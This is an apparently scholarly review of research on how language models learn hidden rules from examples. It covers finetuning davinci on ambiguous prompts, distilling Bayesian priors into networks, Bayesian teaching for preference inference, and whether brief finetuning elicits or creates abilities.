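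Finetuning might also have helped for less interesting reasons, such as the model getting used to the layout, the redacted instruction or the letters X and Y. To check this, Tamkin and colleagues finetuned davinci on a control dataset with the same kinds of sentences, but with only one feature varying within each prompt. They chose the constant feature and its value at random. For example, in a prompt where the subject varied, a boar could be followed by a worm or a firefighter while every location was indoors.

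The models finetuned on the control dataset did not improve on the held-out tasks, so familiarity with the format cannot explain why the ambiguous prompts worked.

Only one feature varies within each control prompt, so a model never has to work out which of two features determines the label. Suppose the first sentence is "The hiker is in the museum", labeled X, and every later sentence is also set indoors. Sentences about humans are then labeled X and sentences about animals Y. The model can get every remaining label right by repeating the first label if the new sentence is of the same kind as the first, and switching if anything relevant has changed.

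This habit fails in the test prompts, where both features vary. Compared with the hiker in the museum, a boar in the museum differs only in subject, and a hiker in the meadow differs only in location. The correct label changes in only one of these comparisons, but the habit changes it in both. The habit is wrong in one of the four possible combinations, when only the unintended feature differs from the first sentence, so its accuracy on test prompts is 75%, the same as that of a learner that always follows one feature. A model could master the control dataset without learning anything that would raise its test accuracy above 75%.

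*When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) describes a parallel in learners trained on artificial problems. For one learner, only 2% of the training problems involved a certain kind of rule. On a measure of how far its predictions moved towards such a rule, it scored 0.33 after one unexpected input and 0.95 after four. A learner trained without any such problems scored 0, as Bayes' rule requires when the prior is zero. Davinci's case was less extreme, since its pretraining text must have contained many cases in which one reading replaced another. But almost every prompt in the ambiguous set gave it further practice in switching between rules, while the control prompts gave it none.

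Tamkin and colleagues conclude that ambiguity was crucial, but the comparison supports a slightly weaker conclusion because the two datasets differ in other ways. The control prompts are easier, so the model makes fewer errors on them for training to correct. Two features also vary independently in the ambiguous prompts, as they do in the test prompts, but not in the control prompts. A stricter control would let both features vary but name the intended one in the instruction. Ambiguity would be the more likely cause of the improvement if training on that dataset also failed to help, but if it helped, practice with two varying features might be enough.

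### How general the new ability is

Tamkin and colleagues suggest that such finetuning may give models a "generalized capacity" to handle different kinds of ambiguous tasks. The held-out tests support some generalization, because a model that had only learned to look for religious leaders, pronouns, proper nouns and negation would not have improved on subject and location.

Pretraining on an enormous variety of text may have helped davinci avoid such a failure, even though it was finetuned on only four tasks. According to *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), networks trained on few different tasks tend to treat every prompt as one of the tasks they have seen, and begin to infer new tasks only as the training becomes more diverse. Those networks learned from a narrow mixture of tasks, without davinci's broad pretraining. The random letters may also have helped by ruling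 out fixed answers.

Still, the held-out tasks were close relatives of the training tasks. All three templates place someone or something in a location, with the same sentence pattern and the same two output letters. They also share vocabulary: the ten indoor locations occur in all three pairs, and the ten human occupations serve both as human subjects and as common nouns. The model trained for the test on subject and location had therefore seen an indoor location in every training sentence, although location never determined the label there. Its use of location in the test is some evidence of generalization, but the test sentences were very similar to those it was trained on.

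Every training and test prompt also has exactly two plausible rules, both easy to put into words and equally likely to be right. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks can leave many more possibilities open, or even an infinite family of them. More candidates do not in themselves require many more examples. With *k* balanced and independent features, the expected number of wrong rules that survive *n* labels is

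2(k − 1) / 2^n

Bringing this below 0.01 takes eight labels with two features and 18 with a thousand. Thinking of the right feature is harder. An AmbiBench sentence has two obvious candidates, but the right rule for a real request may depend on something that neither the instruction nor the examples make prominent. Features in real data are also often correlated, which makes disambiguating examples rare. Practice with two visible, independent features may not help much with either problem.

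Tamkin and colleagues tested the finetuned models only on prompts where the instruction was redacted and the evidence was in the examples. They do not report whether the models also became better at following an informative instruction, which davinci did badly. The models could have become worse at it. If every training prompt had a redacted instruction, a model could do well in training by ignoring the first line and using only the labels. Nguyen and colleagues found a milder effect in networks trained on task descriptions that were sometimes wrong, which kept discounting descriptions after training. Testing the finetuned davinci on a few prompts with informative instructions would have shown whether it had learned to ignore them.

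The researchers did not test the finetuned models on ordinary tasks such as translation or answering questions, so the study also does not show what else the finetuning changed. They did not train the models further to see whether the improvement lasted. They finetuned only davinci, so the results do not show how the effect depends on a model's size or earlier training, or whether a model that already handles ambiguity fairly well, such as text-davinci-002, would gain anything. They also did not try the finetuning on a practical case, such as the ambiguous cloud-storage commands from the same study, but they suggest this for future work.

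The match with text-davinci-002 is also weak evidence about how that model got its ability. A small amount of finetuning with competing rules is enough to produce similar scores, but other kinds of training could lead to the same accuracy on such a simple test. OpenAI did not release text-davinci-002's training data, and the model may also differ from davinci in size and pretraining.

### The lack of repeats on newer models

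Searches in December 2026 found no repeat of the finetuning experiment on a later model. An exact repeat is no longer possible. OpenAI told developers in *GPT-4 API general availability* that they would have to replace their finetuned versions of the older models by January 4, 2024. A company email quoted in the forum thread *Old models are already gone* lists davinci, curie, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 among the models OpenAI was shutting down on that date. OpenAI offered a replacement base model, davinci-002 (different from text-davinci-002), but stopped accepting new finetuning runs on it on October 28, 2024, according to a notice quoted in *Davinci-002 is not available for fine-tuning or does not exist*.

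Closely repeating the experiment on an open model would be easy, since Tamkin and colleagues published their code and data and the training set is tiny. But the original test might be too easy for today's models. If a model already scores near the maximum after two or three labels, finetuning can barely improve it. A useful repeat would need more candidate rules, less obvious features, fewer disambiguating examples, and a separate score for the tied prompts.

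Later research has mostly studied related questions. *Concept-aware Data Construction Improves In-context Learning of Language Models* (2024) comes closest to the original idea. Its method also finetunes models on prompts that contain several examples and depends on how those examples are chosen. Each prompt includes examples that share a reasoning pattern with the final question, so the model benefits from working out the pattern. The method makes the examples informative, but does not deliberately set two rules against each other.

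In *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025) let the model ask the user questions. The model lists possible solutions to a vague problem, then chooses the question whose answer would best narrow them down. In their experiments, this worked better than having the model reason only about which question to ask. In the hawk and director example, such a model could ask whether the label depends on the subject or the location. This avoids the main limit of the AmbiBench approach, in which the model can only wait for the next labelled example.

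Newer benchmarks test how models handle ambiguity in longer, more realistic tasks. *Ambig-DS* (2026) contains 112 data-science tasks, each in a fully specified version and an ambiguous one that leaves unclear what the agent should predict or how its predictions will be scored. Researchers can compare the two versions to measure how much the ambiguity lowers performance, much as AmbiBench did with informative and redacted instructions. The tasks would also be a demanding test for a model finetuned on small ambiguous prompts, because they share none of AmbiBench's templates, letters or two-rule structure.

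## Training a model to infer hidden rules and preferences

Finetuning on 272 ambiguous prompts made davinci better at finding the intended feature, but Tamkin and colleagues did not try to control which rule it would favour before seeing any labels, or how much each label should change its guess. Other researchers have tried to control these things by describing an ideal learner mathematically, using the description to generate many small problems, and training a network on them. Some want to give the network a particular prior over rules, while others want it to get better at updating its beliefs, usually about what a user likes.

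### Writing a prior into a network's weights

A Bayesian learner with a suitable prior can learn a pattern from ten or fewer examples, but the calculations become impractical on millions of words of ordinary text. Neural networks handle such text well but need far more examples. McCoy and Griffiths (2023) tried to combine these strengths in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, published in *Nature Communications* in 2025. Their method, inductive bias distillation, has three steps.

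The first step is to write the desired bias as a Bayesian prior. The rules in this study were formal languages, each a set of strings such as AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. A program builds each language's definition at random from a few kinds of operation, such as joining two pieces, choosing between them, or repeating one. For example, a definition might be "an A, then one or more Cs, then an F or a B". Definitions with fewer operations are more probable, so the prior favours simple rules.

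McCoy and Griffiths next turned the prior into data by sampling 25,000 languages from it, and strings from each language. They had wanted to use the prior of an earlier Bayesian learner, built by Yuan Yang and Steven Piantadosi, but 94.4% of the languages they sampled from it contained only one string. Training a network on enough interesting languages would have required an enormous sample, so they chose different operations for their own prior.

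Finally, the network meta-learns from the samples. In each round, a copy of the network trains on some strings from one language and then takes a test on other strings from the same language. The test errors are used to adjust the original network, so that the next copy will learn that language better. With a single training step per language, the procedure is

θ′ = θ − α ∇L_train(θ)

θ ← θ − β ∇L_test(θ′)

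Here θ is the original network's weights and θ′ is the copy's weights after training. L_train and L_test are the errors on the two sets of strings, α and β are the step sizes, and both gradients are taken with respect to θ. In the experiment, each copy took between 1 and 20 training steps. This procedure, called model-agnostic meta-learning, produces good starting weights. The network still has to change its weights to learn a new language, whereas the finetuned davinci learned each new task from the prompt alone.

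McCoy and Griffiths used an LSTM, an older design than the transformer, because distillation worked less well on transformers. They tested it on 56 languages left out of meta-training, giving it between 1 and 10,000 strings from each. It scored nearly as well as Yang and Piantadosi's Bayesian learner. An identical network without meta-training needed about ten times as many strings to reach the same score. A network trained in the ordinary way on all 25,000 languages merged into one dataset did much worse, so dividing the strings into separate learning problems made a large difference.

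They then trained the network on 8.5 million words that parents had spoken to their children. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words it is choosing between, was 19.67, against 19.75 without meta-training. This small gain is consistent with Bayes' rule, because a prior matters little when there is so much data. The gap was wider, 51.2 against 57.4, with a much smaller network and one thirty-second of the text. The meta-trained network was also usually better at sentences with deep repetition, such as "The book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue", and repetition was one of the operations in the prior. *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks* (2024) applies the same three steps to learning concepts.

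The network may not have acquired the prior that McCoy and Griffiths wrote down, according to a *Comment* on their study by Well, Tarshish and colleagues (2026). They point out that a prior normally influences learning from start to finish, whereas meta-training changes only where learning starts. After that, the network reduces its error on the data with no further influence from the prior. McCoy and Griffiths had trained the network on each new language for only 6 to 15 passes through small training sets. When Well and colleagues extended this to 55 passes, the error on the training strings kept falling while the error on new strings rose, most clearly in languages where few of the test strings had appeared in training.

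They also criticise the original score, which considers only the 25 most frequent strings, many of which appeared in training. One test language consists of some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After 1,000 training strings, the network had a perfect score on this language, but it correctly predicted where a string would end only for strings with up to 38 As. A learner that had found the rule, as Yang and Piantadosi's did, would be right at any length. But no training string had more than 16 As, so the network had done more than memorise them.

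One reply is that brief training itself acts as a prior, since a few steps can only reach weights close to the starting point. Well and colleagues answer that the mathematical results behind this idea hold for much simpler models, and that the resulting prior may not match the intended one. Their objections weaken the claim that the trained network will have the bias a researcher chose, but they don't affect the saving in data.

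### Teaching a model to update on a user's choices

Work such as *MetaICL* (Min, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) shifted meta-learning from updating a model's weights for each new task to giving it examples of the task in the prompt. *MetaICL* finetuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on prompts made up of solved examples, drawn from a collection of 142 existing language datasets. The model became better at learning held-out tasks from examples. The training target was just the correct answer, because nobody had specified how an ideal learner would answer these prompts.

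In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2026), an assistant recommends flights to a simulated user over five rounds. Each round offers three flights, described by departure time, duration, number of stops and price. After each recommendation, the user reveals which flight they prefer. The assistant isn't told the user's preferences and has to infer them from these choices.

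A user's tastes consist of four numbers, one for each feature, chosen from −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. A negative number means that the user likes low values, such as a low price. With the features scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the utility of a flight *o* is

r(o; θ) = θ₁φ₁(o) + θ₂φ₂(o) + θ₃φ₃(o) + θ₄φ₄(o)

where φ contains the flight's features and θ the user's tastes. The user picks the flight with the highest utility. Leaving out the user who is indifferent to everything, there are 5⁴ − 1 = 624 possible users.

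A single choice usually fits many of them. Here are three flights and three users who care only about duration and price:

| Flight | Duration | Price | Wants short (−1), mildly wants cheap (−0.5) | Wants expensive (+1) | Wants short (−1) and cheap (−1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | **−0.65** | **0.9** | −1.1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.85 | 0.1 | **−0.9** |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.75 | 0.5 | −1.0 |

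If the user picks Flight 1, the assistant can rule out the last of these users but cannot distinguish between the other two. A model that has seen only the hawk and the director has the same problem. A later choice between a short, cheap flight and a long, expensive one would show which of the two the user is.

Because there are only 624 possibilities, a program can apply Bayes' rule exactly. Qiu and colleagues call this program the Bayesian Assistant. It starts by giving every user the same probability. After round *i*, in which the user chose flight *o\** from the options *O*, it updates

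q_i(θ) ∝ P(o* | θ, O) × q_{i−1}(θ)

where the likelihood P(o* | θ, O) is 1 if a user with tastes θ would have chosen that flight and 0 otherwise. It then averages the remaining tastes, weighted by their probabilities, and recommends the flight with the highest utility under that average. This is not quite the best way to match the user's choice, since the flight with the highest average utility need not be the most likely favourite. The assistant's accuracy is therefore a very good reference point but not a strict ceiling.

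The assistant recommended the user's preferred flight 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five, compared with 33% for random guessing. Three small open models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, scored 37 or 38% after five rounds, almost the same as after one. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a strong model at the time, reached 51%, and human participants reached 47%. Gemma did not improve when asked to reason step by step or when the conversation was extended to 30 rounds.

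Gemma struggled both to infer a user's tastes and to use them to choose a flight. When Qiu and colleagues put the Bayesian Assistant's estimate of the user's tastes into the prompt, Gemma's recommendations were right 38% of the time, compared with 37% without it. An improvement after training could therefore come from better inference, from better use of what the model had inferred, or from both.

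### Training on guesses and training on correct answers

Qiu and colleagues finetuned the three small models on 6,240 conversations, ten for each simulated user, with 31,200 recommendations in total. They made two versions of the conversations using the same flights. In oracle teaching, the assistant always recommends the flight the user prefers. In Bayesian teaching, it recommends the flight the Bayesian Assistant would have guessed, which is often wrong in the early rounds. In both versions, the user reveals the true choice after each recommendation. Training took one pass through the data and about an hour per model on four data-centre chips. More examples brought no significant improvement.

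The table gives percent accuracy after five rounds. The reference for flights and hotels is the Bayesian Assistant, and the reference for shopping is the same model finetuned directly on shopping conversations.

| Test | Model | Before finetuning | Trained on true choices | Trained on the assistant's guesses | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | Gemma | 37 | 61 | 76 | 81 |
| Flights | Llama | 38 | 62 | 75 | 81 |
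| Flights | Qwen | 37 | 53 | 68 | 81 |
| Hotels | Gemma | 37 | 53 | 66 | 81 |
| Hotels | Llama | 41 | 56 | 65 | 81 |
| Hotels | Qwen | 36 | 48 | 59 | 81 |
| Shopping | Gemma | 54 | 61 | 73 | 84 |
| Shopping | Llama | 59 | 63 | 70 | 82 |
| Shopping | Qwen | 43 | 66 | 69 | 81 |

Training on guesses worked better than training on correct answers in every row. The flight results are the least surprising, because all 624 users appeared in training and only the conversations and flights were new. The hotel test keeps the task's structure but changes the features to distance, price, rating and amenities.

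The shopping test is stronger evidence that the training generalizes. It uses real products from 100 categories, described in ordinary text, and users with goals such as finding a machine-washable shirt in size XL. The possible preferences are too varied for a short list, so an exact Bayesian assistant would be very hard to build. Finetuning on flights still raised shopping accuracy by 11 to 26 points, though the models scored 11 or 12 points lower than models trained directly on shopping.

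Only part of the gain in the shopping task comes from learning more from later rounds. After one round, Gemma already scored 59% with Bayesian teaching and 46% without it, and by the fifth round this 13-point gap had grown to 19 points. The early gap could reflect better use of the first choice, a better grasp of how to act as a recommender, or both. The flight task gives clearer evidence of updating. Between the first and fifth rounds, Gemma improved by 19 points after Bayesian teaching, by 11 after oracle teaching, and not at all without training.

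The training also changed the model's prior. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, models without this training often assume, for example, that everyone wants the cheapest option. Before Bayesian teaching, Gemma's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points for each unit of distance between a user's tastes and the tastes it expected in advance. After Bayesian teaching, Gemma, much like the Bayesian Assistant, no longer did worse for users with unexpected tastes.

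Giving up the old prior is a disadvantage when that prior is right. Qiu and colleagues also collected choices from 500 people. The untrained models predicted these choices well from the beginning because most people do want cheap flights, but they did not improve from round to round. On simulated users with the same tastes as the participants had stated, untrained Gemma scored about 60%, far above its 37% across all 624 simulated users. The models trained on the assistant's guesses improved over the rounds, and some of them overtook the untrained versions. Testing only on typical customers would have made the training look much less useful, even though the models' updating had improved just as much.

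### Why an uncertain teacher can be more useful

A teacher who is often wrong beats one who is always right, probably because the first teacher's answers follow more closely from the evidence in the conversation. Suppose the user's earlier choices give Flight 1 a 60% chance of being the favourite, Flight 2 30% and Flight 3 10%, and that Flight 1 also has the highest average utility. The Bayesian Assistant will recommend Flight 1. The user will choose one of the other flights 40% of the time, and nothing in the conversation so far indicates when.

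With unlimited data, this would not matter, because a language model learns to match the frequencies of the answers in its training data. It would eventually assign the three flights probabilities of 60, 30 and 10% and recommend the first. But almost none of the 6,240 conversations occurs twice. Each true choice is a single noisy draw, so the model has to average over many loosely similar cases to learn what the evidence supported. The assistant's recommendations, by contrast, depend only on information the model can also see, so each one shows what follows from the evidence. Training on true choices can also teach the model the bad habit of sounding sure in the first round, because the assistant in those conversations is never wrong.

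Qiu and colleagues ruled out two simpler explanations for why the Bayesian Assistant was a better teacher than the oracle. One was that any errors would help, by stopping the model from memorising the data. To test this, they replaced 40% of the oracle's recommendations with random wrong ones, about as many as the Bayesian Assistant gets wrong. This lowered Gemma's final accuracy from 61% to 45%. Training on the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations gave 76%.

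The other possibility was that the Bayesian Assistant's advantage came from its prior, which matched the simulated users exactly. To test this, the researchers gave it other priors and finetuned Gemma on the resulting guesses. Gemma reached 71% accuracy when the prior was taken from its own expectations, and 66% when the prior favored tastes opposite to the users'. A well-matched prior helped, but even guesses based on a badly mistaken prior were better training data than the users' true choices, so much of the benefit must come from how the Bayesian Assistant updated its prior.

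This problem is smaller in the ambiguous prompts of Tamkin and colleagues, which also used correct labels throughout. From the formula for the full Bayesian learner, the expected number of labels in a prompt that it gets wrong is

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … ≈ 1

With 4 to 20 sentences in a prompt, only about one label in twelve is unpredictable, and it usually comes near the start. In the flight conversations, about two in five of the ideal assistant's guesses are wrong. Replacing the early labels with an ideal learner's probabilities might still improve training on ambiguous prompts, but there is less room for improvement than in the flight conversations. The case for it would be stronger with vaguer requests, where there is often too little evidence to determine the answer.

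### What changed inside the model

Good recommendations don't prove that a model has formed beliefs about the user. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) looks for such beliefs in three versions of Gemma 2 9B from Qiu and colleagues: the original, one trained on true choices (the oracle-trained model), and one trained on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses (the Bayes-trained model).

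In the final round, the Bayes-trained model gave the same recommendation as the Bayesian Assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the oracle-trained model. When the Bayes-trained model disagreed with the assistant, it gave an average probability of 52% to the assistant's second choice and 17% to its last. When the oracle-trained model disagreed, the figures were 48% and 26%. The Bayes-trained model's uncertainty also correlated more strongly with the assistant's (0.61 against 0.30).

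The researchers then trained probes, simple functions that estimate a quantity from a network's internal activity. They trained the probes to predict the Bayesian Assistant's belief, just before the last recommendation, about the user's taste for each feature. In both finetuned models, this belief became readable in the middle layers, roughly layers 15 to 25 of 42. The average divergence from the assistant's belief, which is 0 for a perfect match, fell to 0.25 for the Bayes-trained model and 0.40 for the oracle-trained one. The same probes recovered almost nothing from the original model.

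A network can hold information without using it, so Tsvilodub and colleagues tested whether these beliefs affect the recommendation by inserting one. They averaged the internal activity from 500 conversations in which, for example, the user clearly wanted a low price, and blended that average into the activity of another conversation. Then they checked whether the model changed its recommendation in the cases where the Bayesian Assistant would have changed its own, and kept it in the others. The table shows how often the model matched the Bayesian Assistant in this way, with the two kinds of case weighted equally.

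| | Belief taken from the Bayes-trained model | Belief taken from the oracle-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted into the Bayes-trained model | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Inserted into the oracle-trained model | 0.61 | 0.52 |

A score of 0.52 is close to chance, so the oracle-trained model's own beliefs had little influence on what it recommended. Receiving the Bayes-trained model's better beliefs helped, but not enough to close the gap between the two models. The Bayes-trained model lost much of its advantage when it received poorer beliefs. Bayesian teaching seems to have improved both the model's beliefs and its use of them.

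A separate calculation supports the same conclusion. Tsvilodub and colleagues passed the beliefs read out by the probes to an ordinary program, which calculated the utilities and picked a flight. With the Bayes-trained model's beliefs, the program agreed with the Bayesian Assistant 86% of the time, compared with 84% for the model itself. With the oracle-trained model's beliefs, it agreed 78% of the time, compared with 69% for the model itself. Using the program for the final step therefore narrows the gap between the two models from 15 points to 8, and the remaining gap reflects the quality of their beliefs.

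These figures are estimates. The researchers chose the layers and positions for the insertions to suit the Bayes-trained model, so the oracle-trained model may use its beliefs at other layers and positions. Editing a single layer and position had no effect, and the recommendations changed only when the edits covered eight layers and 33 positions. The model therefore does not store the user's tastes in one place. Smaller sets of results for Llama and Qwen follow a similar pattern.

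### How varied and how large the training data must be

In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied how varied the training tasks need to be. They trained transformers on linear functions and varied how much of the space of possible functions the training tasks covered. With narrow coverage, the networks could learn a new function from the prompt only if it resembled the training tasks. Once the coverage was broad enough, they could learn functions from the whole space. Diverse training tasks were also important for the gains in *MetaICL*.

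But the training tasks do not have to be varied. In *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025) took the formal languages of McCoy and Griffiths and meta-trained the same kind of network on samples from 5,000 of them, sometimes favouring simple languages and sometimes complex ones. Both kinds of sample worked equally well, which is hard to explain if the network was absorbing the prior the languages were sampled from. They then meta-trained on a single language in which every string consisted of equal numbers of As, Bs and Cs in that order, and this worked at least as well as the 5,000 languages. Meta-training on a very simple language, such as a row of As of any length, hardly helped.

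Goodale and colleagues conclude that the network learned to count and could then use counting to learn other languages. The GRU, a similar design that cannot count, gained nothing from the same training. Their conclusion is an inference, because they did not look inside the networks for a counter, and counting helps with many of their test languages. If they are right, meta-training mainly made certain rules easier to learn. This differs from making a network favour one rule over another when it could learn either, and distinguishing the two effects would require a test on examples that fit both rules equally well.

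Even the single language provided varied training data, because Goodale and colleagues changed which symbols stood for A, B and C in every round, so the network could not succeed by remembering strings. The random X and Y labels in the ambiguous prompts serve the same purpose. The flight conversations also come from a single narrow domain, but they cover every combination of tastes equally. If all the simulated users had wanted cheap flights, a model could have done well by always recommending the cheapest, and would have learned nothing that helped it recommend hotels or shirts. A training set seems to need enough variation to make every shortcut fail, and problems that require the skill being taught. The four tasks of Tamkin and colleagues may have been enough for this reason, although two features and one sentence pattern allow more shortcuts than 624 simulated users do.

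The datasets differ greatly in size:

| Study | Network before this training | Learning problems | Answers or strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamkin and colleagues | davinci, pretrained | 272 prompts | about 3,300 labels |
| Qiu and colleagues | three small assistants, pretrained and instruction-trained | 6,240 conversations | 31,200 recommendations |
| McCoy and Griffiths | LSTM with random weights | 25,000 languages | about 2.6 million training strings |

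The last figure is based on an average of about 105 training strings per language and excludes the 1,000 test strings that the researchers drew for each language. By number of problems, the flight dataset is about 23 times as large as the ambiguous one, and the collection of languages is about 92 times as large. The LSTM needed the most data because it was trained from scratch, while the other networks could already process written language.

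The flight task is also harder than the ambiguous prompts, because a model has to tell apart 624 users instead of two features and weigh four quantities against each other. A few hundred prompts could therefore plausibly be enough for the simpler skill. The small dataset also led to more weight updates. Tamkin and colleagues updated davinci after every prompt, which makes 272 updates in a single pass, while Qiu and colleagues used batches of 128 conversations and updated each model only about 49 times.

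## Whether brief finetuning adds an ability or brings out one already there

Davinci improved greatly after training on a few hundred prompts, and there are two ways to read a result like that. The training may have built a way of learning that the model did not have before. Or pretraining had already built it, and finetuning only made the model use it. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, call the first teaching and the second elicitation. The two readings lead to different expectations:

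| | If training added the ability | If training brought it out |
|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Many examples, with slow progress until they cover every part of the skill | Few examples, with most of the gain from the first ones |
| Transfer | Mainly to tasks like those in training | As far as the ability already reached in the base model |
| Reversibility | Further training could erase it for good | Further training could hide it, but a prompt or a few examples should restore it |

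The row on reversibility is an inference from the two readings, not a tested result.

Accuracy alone cannot separate the readings, because an unused ability and a missing one can produce the same scores before training. Donoway and colleagues therefore measure how much information a model takes from its training data. During the first pass through the data, they add up how badly the model predicts each label just before learning from it. They then subtract the errors that the finished model would make on the same number of new examples:

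EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test(θ*)

EDL stands for excess description length. The loss ℓ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label, θᵢ₋₁ is the model before example *i*, and L_test(θ*) is the finished model's average loss on new examples. Using base-2 logarithms gives the result in bits.

Elicitation should require little information in total, and the amount per example should fall as the dataset grows. With teaching, the amount per example can rise at first, because a model that lacks several parts of a skill gains little until it has seen most of them. *Bits That Count* reports that elicitation needs orders of magnitude less information than teaching, and that one training example is sometimes enough. If a model already has several ways of answering, one example may show it which to use. The paper also gives causal evidence that first teaching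 models a skill the target task required, such as multiplication, reduced the information the task then needed by a factor of roughly 10 to 100.

Finetuning can also work with very few trainable parameters. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully finetuned one.

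### Instruction following without instructions

The best-known evidence that brief finetuning brings out an existing ability comes from *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024). A base model continues text, so it may respond to a request for a recipe by writing another request. Developers usually fix this with instruction tuning, which is finetuning on requests paired with good answers. Hewitt and colleagues removed parts of this training to find out which were necessary.

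In one experiment, they finetuned on 1,030 good answers without the requests. The other experiments kept the requests, but each covered a single narrow task, with 374 to 1,000 examples. They then gave the models general questions, and a language model judged each answer against one from an instruction-tuned version of the same model. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each model won, adjusted for answer length, where 50 would mean equal quality.

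| Training | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Answers without requests | 43.3 | 43.7 |
| Maths word problems | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| Poems | 22.9 | 21.9 |
| Recipes | 14.6 | 21.5 |
| Short Python programs | 16.9 | 10.4 |
| Chess games | 2.1 | 6.3 |

The first experiment never showed the models which answer belonged to which request, so they must have learned this in pretraining. Answers often begin by repeating the request, which may weaken this inference, but OLMo still won 43.3% of comparisons when the researchers removed most of these repetitions. Replacing the words "user" and "assistant" in the prompt format with "A" and "B" also made little difference.

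Before instruction tuning, Llama-2-7B gave the right answer to a request a higher probability than a good answer to a different request 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% after tuning. The base model could already match answers to requests, but it gave even higher probability to text that was not an answer at all.

The models trained on a single task mostly did not carry its style over to other questions. The one trained on poems explained in ordinary prose how the US states got their names. The one trained on maths used the format of its training data for similar problems, but elsewhere it kept only traces, such as ending an answer with four hash signs and a number. The exception was the model trained on chess, which answered nearly every question with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is partly because chess games have such predictable openings.

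Hewitt and colleagues also changed the output of Llama-2-7B without further training, using three rules. The rules gradually raise the probability of ending the answer, adjust the probabilities of 15 words and symbols, and penalise repetition. With them, the model won 24.4% of comparisons, about as many as the best model trained on one task. Removing any one rule lowered this to between 10.4% and 16.3%. In a blog post also called *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt says that finetuning on one task probably does not teach these particular rules. The result still shows that a very simple change can be enough to make a pretrained model follow instructions.

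Pretraining text may contain examples of instructions and answers. OLMo showed similar results, though its developers had not deliberately included any such examples. Even if the ability came from such examples, finetuning would still have brought it out.

### The dispute over superficial alignment

These results support the 2023 superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that the later training that turns it into an assistant mainly teaches format and style. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes this as a dominant view and cites evidence that about 1,000 examples can be enough for this later training and that finetuning mostly changes stylistic words.

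*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) calls the hypothesis an oversimplification at best. Across several model families, performance kept rising with the number of finetuning examples, following a power law. For maths and multi-step questions, a handful of examples was enough to teach the style, but accuracy improved a great deal with more.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that both sides have been using vague terms. They ask instead for the length of the shortest program that makes a given model reach a given score. The program can contain a prompt, training data or changes to the weights, and its length counts everything except the model and standard software. Under this definition, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that pretrained models can do many difficult tasks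 with a short program.

On a set of school maths problems, a program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the accuracy of the pretrained Olmo3 32B to 72.2%. Without such a program, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. But SmolLM3, a smaller model, reached its best maths score only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes. After the developers' own post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought little further gain. This fits the power law too, since the first large gain can take few bits and the last few points many more. The lengths are upper limits, as there may be shorter programs that nobody has found.

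However, a short program doesn't prove that the ability was already there. A rule for rewarding correct answers takes few bits to write down, but it can start a long training process that builds something new. For example, in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small transformer to rewrite strings of symbols one step at a time, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only a correct final symbol in a valid format. On the harder problems, the model had to combine steps to fit a solution within the output limit.

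The pretrained symbol-rewriting model solved none of the problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts by using valid shortcuts that had never appeared as steps in its training data. Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained language model, showed a similar effect when it simplified logical circuits. But the symbol-rewriting model needed about 12,500 training iterations before it used one main type of shortcut more often than single steps. These results are good evidence that training can add abilities, but not that a few hundred examples are enough to do so.

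Having all the parts of a skill may not be enough either. In experiments with three small models, *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) found that some could carry out every step of a task but did not improve with reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution for it to reward. A modest amount of supervised training on combining the steps made large gains possible. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) shows theoretically that, in the worst case, training with rewards for final answers can take exponentially many reward checks to improve much on the base model. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) similarly reports that a little supervised training taught a model with a billion weights the form of an answer, and reinforcement learning then improved its reasoning.

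*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) separates the two by what a model can already produce in a practical number of attempts. Training that makes those behaviours more frequent is elicitation, and training that adds to them is creation. Supervised finetuning and reinforcement learning can each do both. A large jump in accuracy does not show which occurred, because elicitation alone can cause one. Multiplying the odds of a behaviour by 100 raises its probability from 1% to about 50%.

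The superficial alignment hypothesis is therefore too strong as a claim about all post-training. It holds up much better for brief finetuning on ordinary examples, which is the case that matters for the 272 prompts.

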